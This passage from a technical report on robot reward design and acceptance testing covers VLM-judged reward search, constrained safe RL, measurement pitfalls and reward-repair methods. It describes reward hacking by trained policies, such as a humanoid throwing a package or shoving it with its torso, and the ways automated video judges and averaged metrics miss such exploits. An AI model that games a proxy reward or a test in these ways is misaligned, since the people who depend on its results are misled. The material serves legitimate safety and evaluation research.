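The twisted waist didn't stop the humanoid from walking. In other cases, a robot completes its task in a way that the instruction rules out, so the success rate counts the very behaviour that people would object to. Lee and colleagues measured this in their study of the Reward Design Agent, the system that revises its subtasks and reward code after a vision-language model has reviewed recordings of the trained policies. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who built RoboReward.)

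The study covers 16 simulated tasks. Twelve are tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, and four are HumanoidBench tasks in which a humanoid pushes an object, delivers a package, goes through a door or makes a basketball lay-up. Each benchmark has its own yes-or-no test of success. The paper also uses a second score, which it calls alignment. GPT-4.1 rates videos of the policy from 1 to 5 on how well the behaviour follows the instruction, and the paper converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1.

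Lee and colleagues compared their system with Eureka, which revises reward code using numerical records but no video. Both systems used the same language model, training budget and instructions. The researchers also trained policies on the benchmarks' hand-written dense rewards and on a sparse reward given only for success.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
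|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| People, dense reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| People, sparse reward | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Eureka has the highest success rate on the humanoid tasks but is well behind on alignment. The sparse reward solved two tabletop tasks, pushing and pulling a cube, and almost nothing else. For the dense reward on the humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives 0.08 for success and 0.25 for alignment, but its chart shows lower figures. The chart is probably correct, because its figures match the averages of the paper's results for the individual tasks.

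In the package task, a policy scored high for success but low for alignment. The robot has to walk to the package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's policy succeeded in 95 percent of rollouts but scored only 0.29 for alignment, because the humanoid threw the package. The Reward Design Agent's policy always succeeded and scored 0.67 for alignment.

A throw could pass the benchmark's success test. In the code that Lee and colleagues print, the package counts as delivered if its horizontal distance from the target is less than 10 cm, and the rollout ends as soon as that condition holds. The code doesn't check the package's height or speed, or whether the robot is touching it, so a package flying over the target at head height would count. The simulated package is also easy to throw because it weighs only about 2.6 kg, even though it is an 80 cm cube.

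Early in its search, the Reward Design Agent produced a similar policy, in which the humanoid leaned its torso against the package and shoved it to the target. Success was at 100 percent but alignment was only 0.30, so a search that stopped at full success would have kept this policy. After the video analysis identified weak contact from the hands, the system rewrote the reward function so that moving the package earned reward only while both hands were in position. In a separate comparison on the package task and a charger-plugging task, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

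These alignment scores depend on GPT-4.1's ratings, which Lee and colleagues do not report checking against people's judgements. The basketball results suggest that they needed to. The Reward Design Agent's policy received full marks for alignment, a rating meant for videos in which the robot achieves every goal, but its success rate was zero. Lee and colleagues say that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it into the basket. Without the basketball task, the gap in humanoid alignment between the two systems shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

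The study also used only three training seeds per task and five videos per policy, so the averages are rough. The finding that a policy threw the package is easier to trust, because anyone can see it in the recordings without a rating scale.

A team that wants a model to judge its videos should test the model as it would test a learned reward. People can rate a few dozen of the same videos, including some staged failures such as a thrown block, without seeing the model's ratings. The judge should also be different from any model that guided training, since the search may have favoured behaviour that the first model wrongly rates well. Lee and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 in the search and GPT-4.1 for evaluation, although two models from one company may well make some of the same mistakes.

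### Counting violations separately from reward

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning describe a task with two kinds of function. A reward function measures how well the robot does the job, and one or more cost functions measure what it should avoid. The designer sets a limit, d, for each cost. With a single cost, the aim is to find the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

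where J_r is the expected return and J_c is the expected total cost. The technical name for this is a constrained Markov decision process.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei keep costs out of the reward in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because no formula can convert a safety requirement into the correct penalty weight before training. As with the penalty for knocking over the cup, the weight can easily be too small or too large. A fixed weight also does nothing to limit violations during training, which matters when a physical robot is learning.

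The same problem affects evaluation. Suppose the block-and-bin arm earns 10 points for a success and loses 2 for a rollout that breaks a limit. The figures below are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 90% | 96% |
| Rollouts that break a limit | 2% | 15% |
| Average return | 8.96 | 9.30 |

Policy B has a higher return and success rate than policy A, but it breaks a limit more than seven times as often. If the team can tolerate violations in at most 5 percent of rollouts, only policy A is acceptable, and nobody could tell this from the return.

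Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which doing the job conflicts with avoiding harm. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), presents it as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they learn. The tests included ordinary algorithms such as PPO, which ignore harm, to show that good task performance doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

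*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended these tasks and compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. The safety violations it tracks include touching a pillar, displacing a fragile vase, entering a hazardous area and moving too fast. In one task, the robot gets the highest return by running around a circle, but part of the circle lies beyond walls that it must not cross. A policy that stays inside the walls has to leave the circle and gets a lower return, so ranking by return alone would wrongly place it below a policy that keeps crossing them.

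Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's task performance, how well it satisfies the limits, and the average rate of violations over the whole of training. The violation rate during training is essential if a real arm was knocking things over while it learned. For a policy trained only in simulation, the acceptance decision depends on the other two.

An average cost can still hide serious behaviour. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.1 hard knocks per rollout. A policy that has one hard knock in every ten rollouts just meets this limit, and so does a policy that has ten in a single rollout and none in the next 99. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability that the total cost in a rollout exceeds some amount, or limiting the average cost over the worst few percent of rollouts.

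The block-and-bin arm's limits apply at every step, so the natural measure is the share of rollouts that break any limit. The report should also give the largest violation, because grips of 21 and 200 newtons both count as breaking a 20-newton limit.

Critics of this approach say that people can get cost functions wrong just as they get rewards wrong, so adding costs may only move the problem from one to the other. Ray and colleagues reply that costs, like rewards, can be learned from people's judgements. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both.

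The twisted waist partly supports the critics, because a report that listed collisions and falls but not joint angles would not have shown it. When the team has defined the right violation, reporting it separately can be decisive, as in the 2026 drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, where wrong-object failures rose along with success.

### How the test can give the wrong answer

A team that measures outcomes and violations can still measure them badly. Bora describes several such errors, all from one author's work on a simulated humanoid with a single training seed. These examples show how such errors can arise, but not how common they are.

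In one case, averaging the joint errors hid a failure. The humanoid was learning to stand on one leg and lift the other by following a reference motion. The training program enlarged the reference motion whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The policy kept both feet on the ground, and its lifting hip missed the target by 59° (1.03 radians), but the logged average error stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 radians.

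The average covered about ten joints and the whole duration of the motion. If one joint misses by 1.03 radians for 30 percent of that time, it adds only

0.3 × 1.03 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians.

The test could not have caught this fault, because to fail it by itself, the joint would have had to miss by more than 10 × 0.25 / 0.3, or about 8.3 radians, which is more than a full turn. The policy passed all seven checks, and the motion grew as fast as the schedule allowed. A test for falls didn't help either, because a robot with both feet on the ground can easily stay upright.

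Bora's remedy is to measure the peak error across only the joints that the motion moves, and to add a physical test of the outcome. The lifted foot must carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the lift and must reach a minimum height. Bora also recommends recording how often policies fail a test, since a test that no policy ever fails gives no information about skill. A team can check whether a test can be failed by running it on something that ought to fail, such as a robot that stands still.

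A test can also be impossible to pass. Bora at first required the foot to be off the ground for 50 percent of the lifting phase, but at half size the reference motion kept it off the ground for only about 30 percent. Replaying the reference motion on the robot before training would have shown this in one rollout.

Another error came from the random variation that training adds to a policy's actions. In the training log, foot height reached 61 to 69 percent of its target. Without the variation, the robot didn't lift its foot at all. Random changes of about 40° in the ankle commands had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. The foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight.

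More training rollouts would only have measured this false lift more precisely. Bora's remedy is to test the policy without the training noise and to count foot height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton. More generally, an acceptance test should run the policy as it will run on the robot. A diffusion policy normally keeps its random starting noise on the real robot, so its test should include it.

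The timing of a test also matters. In the push test described at the start of this report, synchronised resets made a weak push look more dangerous than a strong one. Giving each robot its own random push time fixes this. In the corrected results, which cover 32 robots and pushes from four directions, stronger pushes are more dangerous.

| Push | Falls while walking | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
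| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

An apparent difference between pushes from the left and the right also disappeared. Bora spread the pushes over one second, which is longer than one step cycle. The length of this window affects the result slightly, because if a cycle takes 0.8 seconds, a one-second window covers a quarter of it twice and the rest once. A window of 0.8 or 1.6 seconds would cover every part equally.

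Correct measurements can still be used to support a false claim. Suppose the strongest push that causes no falls is 1.5 metres per second from the front, 1.0 from behind, 0.5 from the left and 2.0 from the right. The robot withstands pushes from every direction only up to 0.5, the smallest of these. Bora's program looked for the largest push with no falls in any one direction, which here would give 2.0. It reported no falls even though the robot fell 38 percent of the time in another direction. A claim about every direction needs the minimum over directions, and the same applies to claims about every layout, object or floor surface.

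The team should compare all checkpoints on one fixed set of tests. Many training programs make the task harder as the policy improves, but the saved policy file often doesn't include the current difficulty. When Bora resumed training from a saved policy, the top commanded speed dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second and the average terrain level from 5.6 to 3.5. A lower fall rate after such a restart may only mean that the terrain is easier. The team should also save the difficulty settings with the policy.

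Those tests should also vary whatever training held constant. One of Bora's policies was trained with the robot's arms fixed. When the robot held one arm out sideways, the extra load on its hip made it fall within about two seconds. Repeated tests with the arms in their usual position would not have revealed this failure, no matter how many were run.

### Accepting or rejecting a policy

The team training the block-and-bin arm can turn these precautions into a procedure:

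1. Choose among the saved policies using the development layouts only. Then freeze the chosen policy, the specification and the test code.
2. Run the test on copies of good and bad behaviour, such as a careful placement, a throw and an arm that doesn't move, and confirm that it passes and fails the right ones.
3. Run the frozen policy on the layouts held back for acceptance, without training noise unless the deployed policy will use it. Vary the starting positions, the block and the timing of any disturbance independently between rollouts.
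4. Accept a rollout only if every outcome predicate holds at the end and no behaviour limit was broken at any step. Take the peak values from the reward ledger's step-by-step entries, but ignore the return.
5. Report successes and violations for each layout as well as overall, and name the worst layout.
6. Have people watch every violation, a random sample of successes, and the rollouts with the highest returns. If they object to something that passed, add it to the specification and repeat the test on new layouts.
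7. Repeat the test on the physical arm, starting with low force and speed limits in the controller.

The team also has to decide how many rollouts are enough. Suppose the arm completes 100 acceptance rollouts without breaking a limit. If the true probability of a violation in each rollout is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

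(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.03. A clean test of 100 rollouts therefore rules out violation rates above about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, but not rates below that. An arm that places 1,000 blocks a day and breaks a limit in 3 percent of rollouts would do so about 30 times a day.

| Rollouts, none with a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
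| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When no violations occur, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is close to 3 divided by the number of rollouts, except in very small tests. With 100 rollouts, the bound is about 3 percent, and a single violation raises it to about 4.7 percent. Similarly, if 97 of the 100 rollouts succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 92 percent.

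The bound applies to the conditions as a whole. If the 100 rollouts cover ten layouts with ten rollouts each, observing no violations in one layout rules out only violation rates above 26 percent for that layout. A team needs far more rollouts per layout to claim that the arm is safe in every one.

The calculation also assumes that the rollouts are independent, that they resemble the arm's real work, and that the sensors detect every violation. Running the same starting position 100 times may provide little more evidence than running it once. If the force sensor misses half of the violations, 100 rollouts with no recorded violations are still consistent with a true violation rate of nearly 6 percent.

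Testing many policies and keeping one that passes also invalidates the calculation. Suppose a team has 20 saved policies, each with a true violation rate of 3 percent. Any one of them has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 rollouts without a violation, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 62 percent. The procedure therefore chooses the policy before using the acceptance layouts. A team that retrains a rejected policy and tests it again also gets another chance to pass by luck, so it should record the failed attempts and use new layouts each time.

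On a physical arm, 3,000 rollouts of 20 seconds each would take almost 17 hours, plus the time to put the block back. A simulator can run them much faster, but the bound then applies only to the simulated arm. If even one violation in 1,000 rollouts would be unacceptable, as it might be for an arm that works beside people, the team should enforce the force and speed limits in the controller and test that the controller does so.

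## Repairing the reward and checking the repair

A policy that fails its acceptance test because of its reward needs a new reward, and the right repair depends on what went wrong.

| What the engineer finds | First repair to try |
|---|---|
| A term is too weak or too flat where it matters | Change the term |
| The robot earns a legitimate reward in the wrong way | Make that reward depend on correct behaviour |
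| Breaking a limit earns more than the penalty costs | Replace the penalty with a constraint |
| The fault is unclear, but an acceptable older policy exists | Penalise departures from that policy |
| People can recognise bad behaviour but can't write a rule for it | Correct the reward from their comparisons |
| A learned model rewards movement of the wrong object | Change the images the model scores |
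| No policy could do what the reward asks | Change the task or the reference motion |

### Changing a flat term

To stop the simulated humanoid from creeping forward when told to stand still, Bora added a penalty of w|v|, where v is the speed and w is a weight. It applies only when the command is to stand still. If g′(0) is the benefit per unit of speed as the robot starts to move, the total reward now changes at a rate of

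g′(0) − w,

so standing still has a higher reward than creeping whenever w is greater than g′(0).

Nobody knows g′(0) in advance, but the old policy's drift gives an estimate. With σ = 0.5, a drift of 0.2 m/s implies a benefit of about 1.4. (This assumes that the velocity reward has a weight of 1 and that the benefit is roughly constant at low speeds.)

Bora used a weight of 1.5, and the policy then drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. At that speed the robot still moves 20 to 80 centimetres during a 20-second command to stand, although the theory predicts a best speed of zero. Imperfect balance or incomplete training could explain the remaining drift. The condition also guarantees only that zero is better than nearby speeds, so a much faster movement could still earn more reward.

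The penalty has to switch off when the robot should walk. If it applied at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, perfect walking would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per step and standing still would earn about 0.02. Even when the command is to stand, the penalty applies if the robot takes a quick step to recover from a push, so the push tests need repeating after this repair.

### Making later reward depend on earlier behaviour

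The humanoid that shoved a package with its torso needed a different repair. The designers couldn't remove the reward for moving the package forward, because that was part of the task. Adding a bonus for hand contact might not have been enough. Suppose shoving with the torso scores 1.0 for forward movement and 0.1 for hand contact, while pushing with both hands scores 0.7 and 0.9. If contact has a weight of 0.3, adding the scores still favours the torso, by 1.03 to 0.97. Multiplying the two unweighted scores favours the hands, by 0.63 to 0.10.

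The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues made this change by multiplying the forward-movement reward by the smaller of the left-hand and right-hand contact scores. Multiplying by the average of the two scores would still give half the reward to a robot that pushed with one hand.

Over the search, GPT-4.1's alignment rating for the package task rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The gate was only one of several revisions, so the whole rise can't be attributed to it. On the package task and a charger-plugging task, average success rose from 0.20 with one candidate reward per round to 1.00 with eight, and alignment rose from 0.46 to 0.84. Five rounds with eight candidates each require training 40 policies. When an engineer edits a reward by hand, some first attempts will probably also fail.

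Gating a reward on several conditions can make it sparse. If there are three conditions and an untrained robot meets each one independently 10 percent of the time, the robot receives the reward on one step in a thousand. The designer can keep a separate reward for hand contact to help the robot reach the first stage, but if that reward continues indefinitely, the robot may rest its hands on the package and stop there. Potential-based shaping would avoid that incentive.

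The gate also relies on a proxy. A comment in the system's code describes hand placement in terms of nearness to the package's rear face, so a robot might still earn the reward by holding its hands close to the package while pushing it with its torso.

### Replacing a penalty with a constraint

If a robot breaks a limit because the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty, the designer can increase the penalty's weight, but it is hard to know by how much. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable violation rate, and the training program sets the weight.

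In the notation of the previous section, J_r(π) is the expected return, J_c(π) is the expected cost and d is the limit on that cost. A standard method alternates between two steps. The learner improves the policy on

J_r(π) − λJ_c(π),

and the program then updates the multiplier λ, which acts as the penalty weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)).

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty grows while the policy breaks the limit too often and shrinks when the policy breaks it less often than allowed.

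In the invented block-and-bin example from the previous section, policy A succeeds in 90 percent of rollouts and breaks a limit in 2 percent, while policy B succeeds in 96 percent and breaks a limit in 15 percent. If each success earns 10 points, A has the higher return only when the penalty exceeds about 4.6 points. The original penalty of 2 was too small, but the designer could not have worked out from the specification that it needed to exceed 4.6.

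Suppose the limit is 5 percent, λ starts at 2, η is 10, and the learner always adopts the higher-scoring policy. Policy B exceeds the limit by 10 percentage points, so each update raises λ by 1. At λ = 5, A scores 8.90 and B scores 8.85, so the learner switches to A. A is 3 points under the limit, so each update now lowers λ by 0.3. After two updates λ is 4.4, B scores higher again, and the cycle repeats.

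Over many updates the average violation rate is exactly 5 percent, but a copy of the policy saved at the wrong moment breaks a limit in 15 percent of rollouts. Real policies change more gradually, and smaller adjustments reduce the swings. The team still has to test the copy it intends to use, because a good average over training doesn't show that this copy meets the limit.

A fixed penalty of 5 would have selected A without any swings. But if a new gripper let the rougher policy succeed in 99 percent of rollouts with the same violations, the break-even penalty would rise to 6.9, and a fixed penalty of 5 would select the rougher policy. The multiplier would adjust to the new gripper by itself.

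If no policy the learner can find meets the limit, λ keeps rising until the cost outweighs everything else, and the arm may stop moving. A multiplier that never levels off is a reason to check whether the limit and the task are compatible. The method usually controls only an average cost, so it doesn't replace hard limits in the controller.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The first three repairs require the engineer to know which behaviour to discourage. Another approach penalises the new policy for behaving differently from a reference policy that people already trust. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a version of this idea by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025).

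Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising a positively correlated proxy and getting a lower true return than the reference policy. Training must therefore make things worse than a particular starting point, whereas the definition by Skalse and colleagues requires only that some two policies exist that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also allows the proxy and the true reward to disagree completely in situations the reference policy never visits, where a learner may find an exploit.

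Their method maximises

J_proxy(π) − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1.

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ_ref(s, a) is the reference policy's share. Suppose the reference arm spends 10 percent of its time near the bin, the new arm spends 40 percent, and their behaviour is otherwise the same. Then √χ² is 1. If the reference arm spends only 1 percent of its time there, √χ² rises to 3.9. The penalty is therefore largest when the new policy moves into situations that the reference policy rarely visited.

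Liu and colleagues point out that this method still trusts one particular proxy. Theirs considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. That worst reward is lowest where the new policy spends much more time than the reference policy, as far as the required correlation permits. After standardising the proxy to have an average of 0 and a spread of 1 under the reference policy, they show that training should maximise

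r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward. Subtracting P² means that the policy pays no penalty for the part of its change in behaviour that the increase in proxy reward accounts for.

If the true reward is in the set, this expression is also a guaranteed minimum for the improvement in true reward, on the same standardised scale. For a policy with P = 1.5 and χ² = 6.25, the guaranteed minimum is 0.48 at a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.7 it is −0.38, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

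The method by Liu and colleagues weights its penalty much more heavily than the earlier method does when the proxy is poor. Relative to the proxy reward, the penalty has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, this weight is 3.2, compared with 0.95 in the earlier method. At a correlation of 0.9, the two weights are nearly the same, at 0.48 and 0.44.

They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes, and a language model. None of these tests involved a robot arm or a legged robot. They trained each method with five seeds and chose correlations of 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for the gridworld and the language model. The new policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's, as expected, since they were optimised for that. On the true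 reward, the new policies were only competitive with the earlier ones.

A variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It shows which features' weights would hurt the policy most, which helps locate faults in the proxy. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

This approach depends on a suitable reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that a strong penalty keeps the new policy close to the reference even when the reference is poor, while a weak penalty lets the new policy exploit the proxy. The correlation is also hard to choose because the true reward is unknown.

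Distance from the starting policy doesn't always distinguish good changes from bad ones either. In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues found that policies trained with Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy in KL divergence as policies trained with rewards that did not increase wrong-object failures.

### Correcting the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the reference policy as a source of contrasting examples, so it doesn't have to be good. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction g:

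r_new(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its trajectories with those of the reference policy. A person judges which trajectory in each pair is better. A neural network then learns a correction to the reward that makes the returns match these judgments.

More than one correction can fit the same answers. In the earlier example, hovering returned 78 and finishing the task returned 46, so the correction could add more than 32 to the finished trajectory or subtract more than 32 from the hovering one. The method favours subtraction, on the assumption that reward hacking usually comes from rewarding bad behaviour too highly. It also discourages changes where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Without these two preferences, the corrected reward rewarded the reference policy's mistakes too highly, and performance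 became less stable.

The method was tested on the same traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato problems, with three seeds each. By the end of training, it matched or outperformed every alternative on all four, and its policies outperformed their reference policies. However, a program used the true reward to answer the comparisons. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, which would be a lot of work for people watching robot videos.

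In the tomato gridworld, an agent should water every tomato, but a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the proxy rewards the agent for standing at the sprinkler. One method that failed here ignored the proxy and learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned that trajectories with more visits to tomatoes were better, and it rewarded every visit, although only the first visit to a tomato waters it. The resulting policy stayed at a single tomato.

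The other method corrected the proxy reward but compared only trajectories from its own current policy. That policy passed a few tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. The comparisons raised the reward for those tomatoes, which kept later policies in the same part of the grid. Because those policies never visited the remaining tomatoes, no comparison could show that watering them was better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues (2025) had good results with the second method on robot manipulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the proxies in those tasks already led to meaningful progress. A team whose robot arm only hovers should therefore include some trajectories that come closer to finishing the task, perhaps from a simple hand-written controller.

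### Removing what a learned reward wrongly pays for

Comparisons can correct a reward without anyone identifying the exact fault. In the drawer and stacking experiments, however, Luo and colleagues knew the fault was that Robometer gave high scores for moving an object the instruction didn't name, so they removed the visual evidence of that movement. After each simulated rollout, a program copies the simulator's state, returns every unnamed object to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to the same reward model. If the arm opened the wrong drawer, the new images show that drawer closed.

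In the stacking arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had made wrong-object stacks much more common, three training runs with the re-rendered images cut them from 20 percent to zero and raised task success from 19 to 82 percent. On the simulated drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, close to the results of training on the drawer's actual movement. On the physical arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent after ordinary Robometer training. Success rates were about the same.

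Because rendering the images twice could itself have changed the scores, Luo and colleagues trained a control that rendered the final state again without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so the effect came from resetting the objects.

Two simpler repairs failed. The first set the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved. Successful rollouts on the drawer task often nudge the other drawers, so they lost their reward too. The second scored each rollout again with an instruction naming the wrong drawer and subtracted that score from the original. This ranked wrong-object failures above successes, which makes sense for a model whose scores barely depend on which drawer the instruction names.

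Re-rendering needs a simulator that can reset the objects and a list of the objects the instruction names. It also hides damage to other objects, so a rollout that opens both drawers gets the same reward as one that opens only the named drawer. The new reward stops encouraging the extra movement but doesn't penalise it. If the other drawers must stay still, the team needs a separate penalty for moving them, with a tolerance for small nudges.

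### A pose that no reward could produce

Some failures look like reward problems but have another cause. Bora's humanoid was supposed to stand on one leg while following a reference motion, but it kept both feet on the ground. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each changed the quantity it targeted, but the policy never stood on one leg when tested without training noise.

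The reference motion respected every joint limit, but the robot could not hold the lifted pose because its centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of its supporting foot. To stand still on one foot, a robot needs its centre of mass above that foot, because the ground can push up only on the sole. This robot weighs about 680 newtons, so the offset creates a tipping torque of roughly 143 newton-metres.

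Training combined a reward for matching the reference motion with a large penalty for falling. The best policy was therefore the closest match that didn't fall, and a policy that kept both feet on the ground could meet that standard. Changing the reward weights altered which safe motion counted as closest, but couldn't make the reference motion safe.

Bora repaired the geometry first. Tilting the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres per degree, so correcting the full offset needed about 22 degrees. Bora used 20 degrees, within the joint's 27-degree limit, which left an offset of 0.02 metres. The control program then added the repaired motion directly to the joint targets:

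joint target = default pose + 0.5 × policy action + reference offset.

With the policy's action at zero, the robot followed the repaired motion, which was enough to keep its foot off the ground throughout. A policy that had to discover the sideways tilt from reward moved the supporting joint only 1 to 3 degrees instead of 20.

One rollout of the reference motion would have exposed the fault before any of the seven changes were made. The balance condition applies only to still poses and slow movements, since a running robot's centre of mass can briefly be outside its feet. If one reward term after another improves but the required outcome never appears, an engineer should check whether the robot can physically produce it.

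### Checking the repair

The seven failed changes also show why an improvement in the edited term proves little. The team should evaluate the old and new policies with the same acceptance procedure, on layouts that weren't used to choose the repair. If the exploit revealed a missing requirement, the team should also test both policies against it.

The team should also train a policy on the old reward again, for as long as on the new one. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra training. The starting policy matters too, because an arm that has learned to hover may keep hovering under a corrected reward. In three of their four environments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restarted each round from the reference policy, which avoids carrying over the exploit from the previous round.

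Several seeds are necessary because training runs with the same reward can end differently. Suppose the team trains three policies with each reward, and every policy trained with the repaired reward has fewer violations than every policy trained with the old one. If the repair had no effect, complete separation in either direction would still occur by chance 1 time in 10. The chance falls to 1 in 35 with four runs per reward and 1 in 126 with five. Three runs are common in the studies above. With that few, a very large effect, such as the fall from 20 percent to zero in the stacking task, is still persuasive, but an improvement of a few percentage points is not.

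Longer training can bring a fault back. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained policies on their repaired rewards with new seeds, and the rewards still worked. When they trained longer than they had during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. A team should therefore test a repaired reward over at least as much training as it plans to use.

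Testing under new conditions can also reveal problems that a repair missed. Bora's humanoid barely drifted when it stood with its arms in ordinary positions, but its base moved 0.37 metres during the fastest arm movements. Further training with such movements reduced this to 0.14 metres.

Finally, the team should look for new exploits that the repair encourages. With Bora's speed penalty, a robot could march on the spot. With the contact gate, it could hold its hands near the package without pushing, and with re-rendering, it could open every drawer. The team can add these trajectories to those whose returns it calculates before the next training run.
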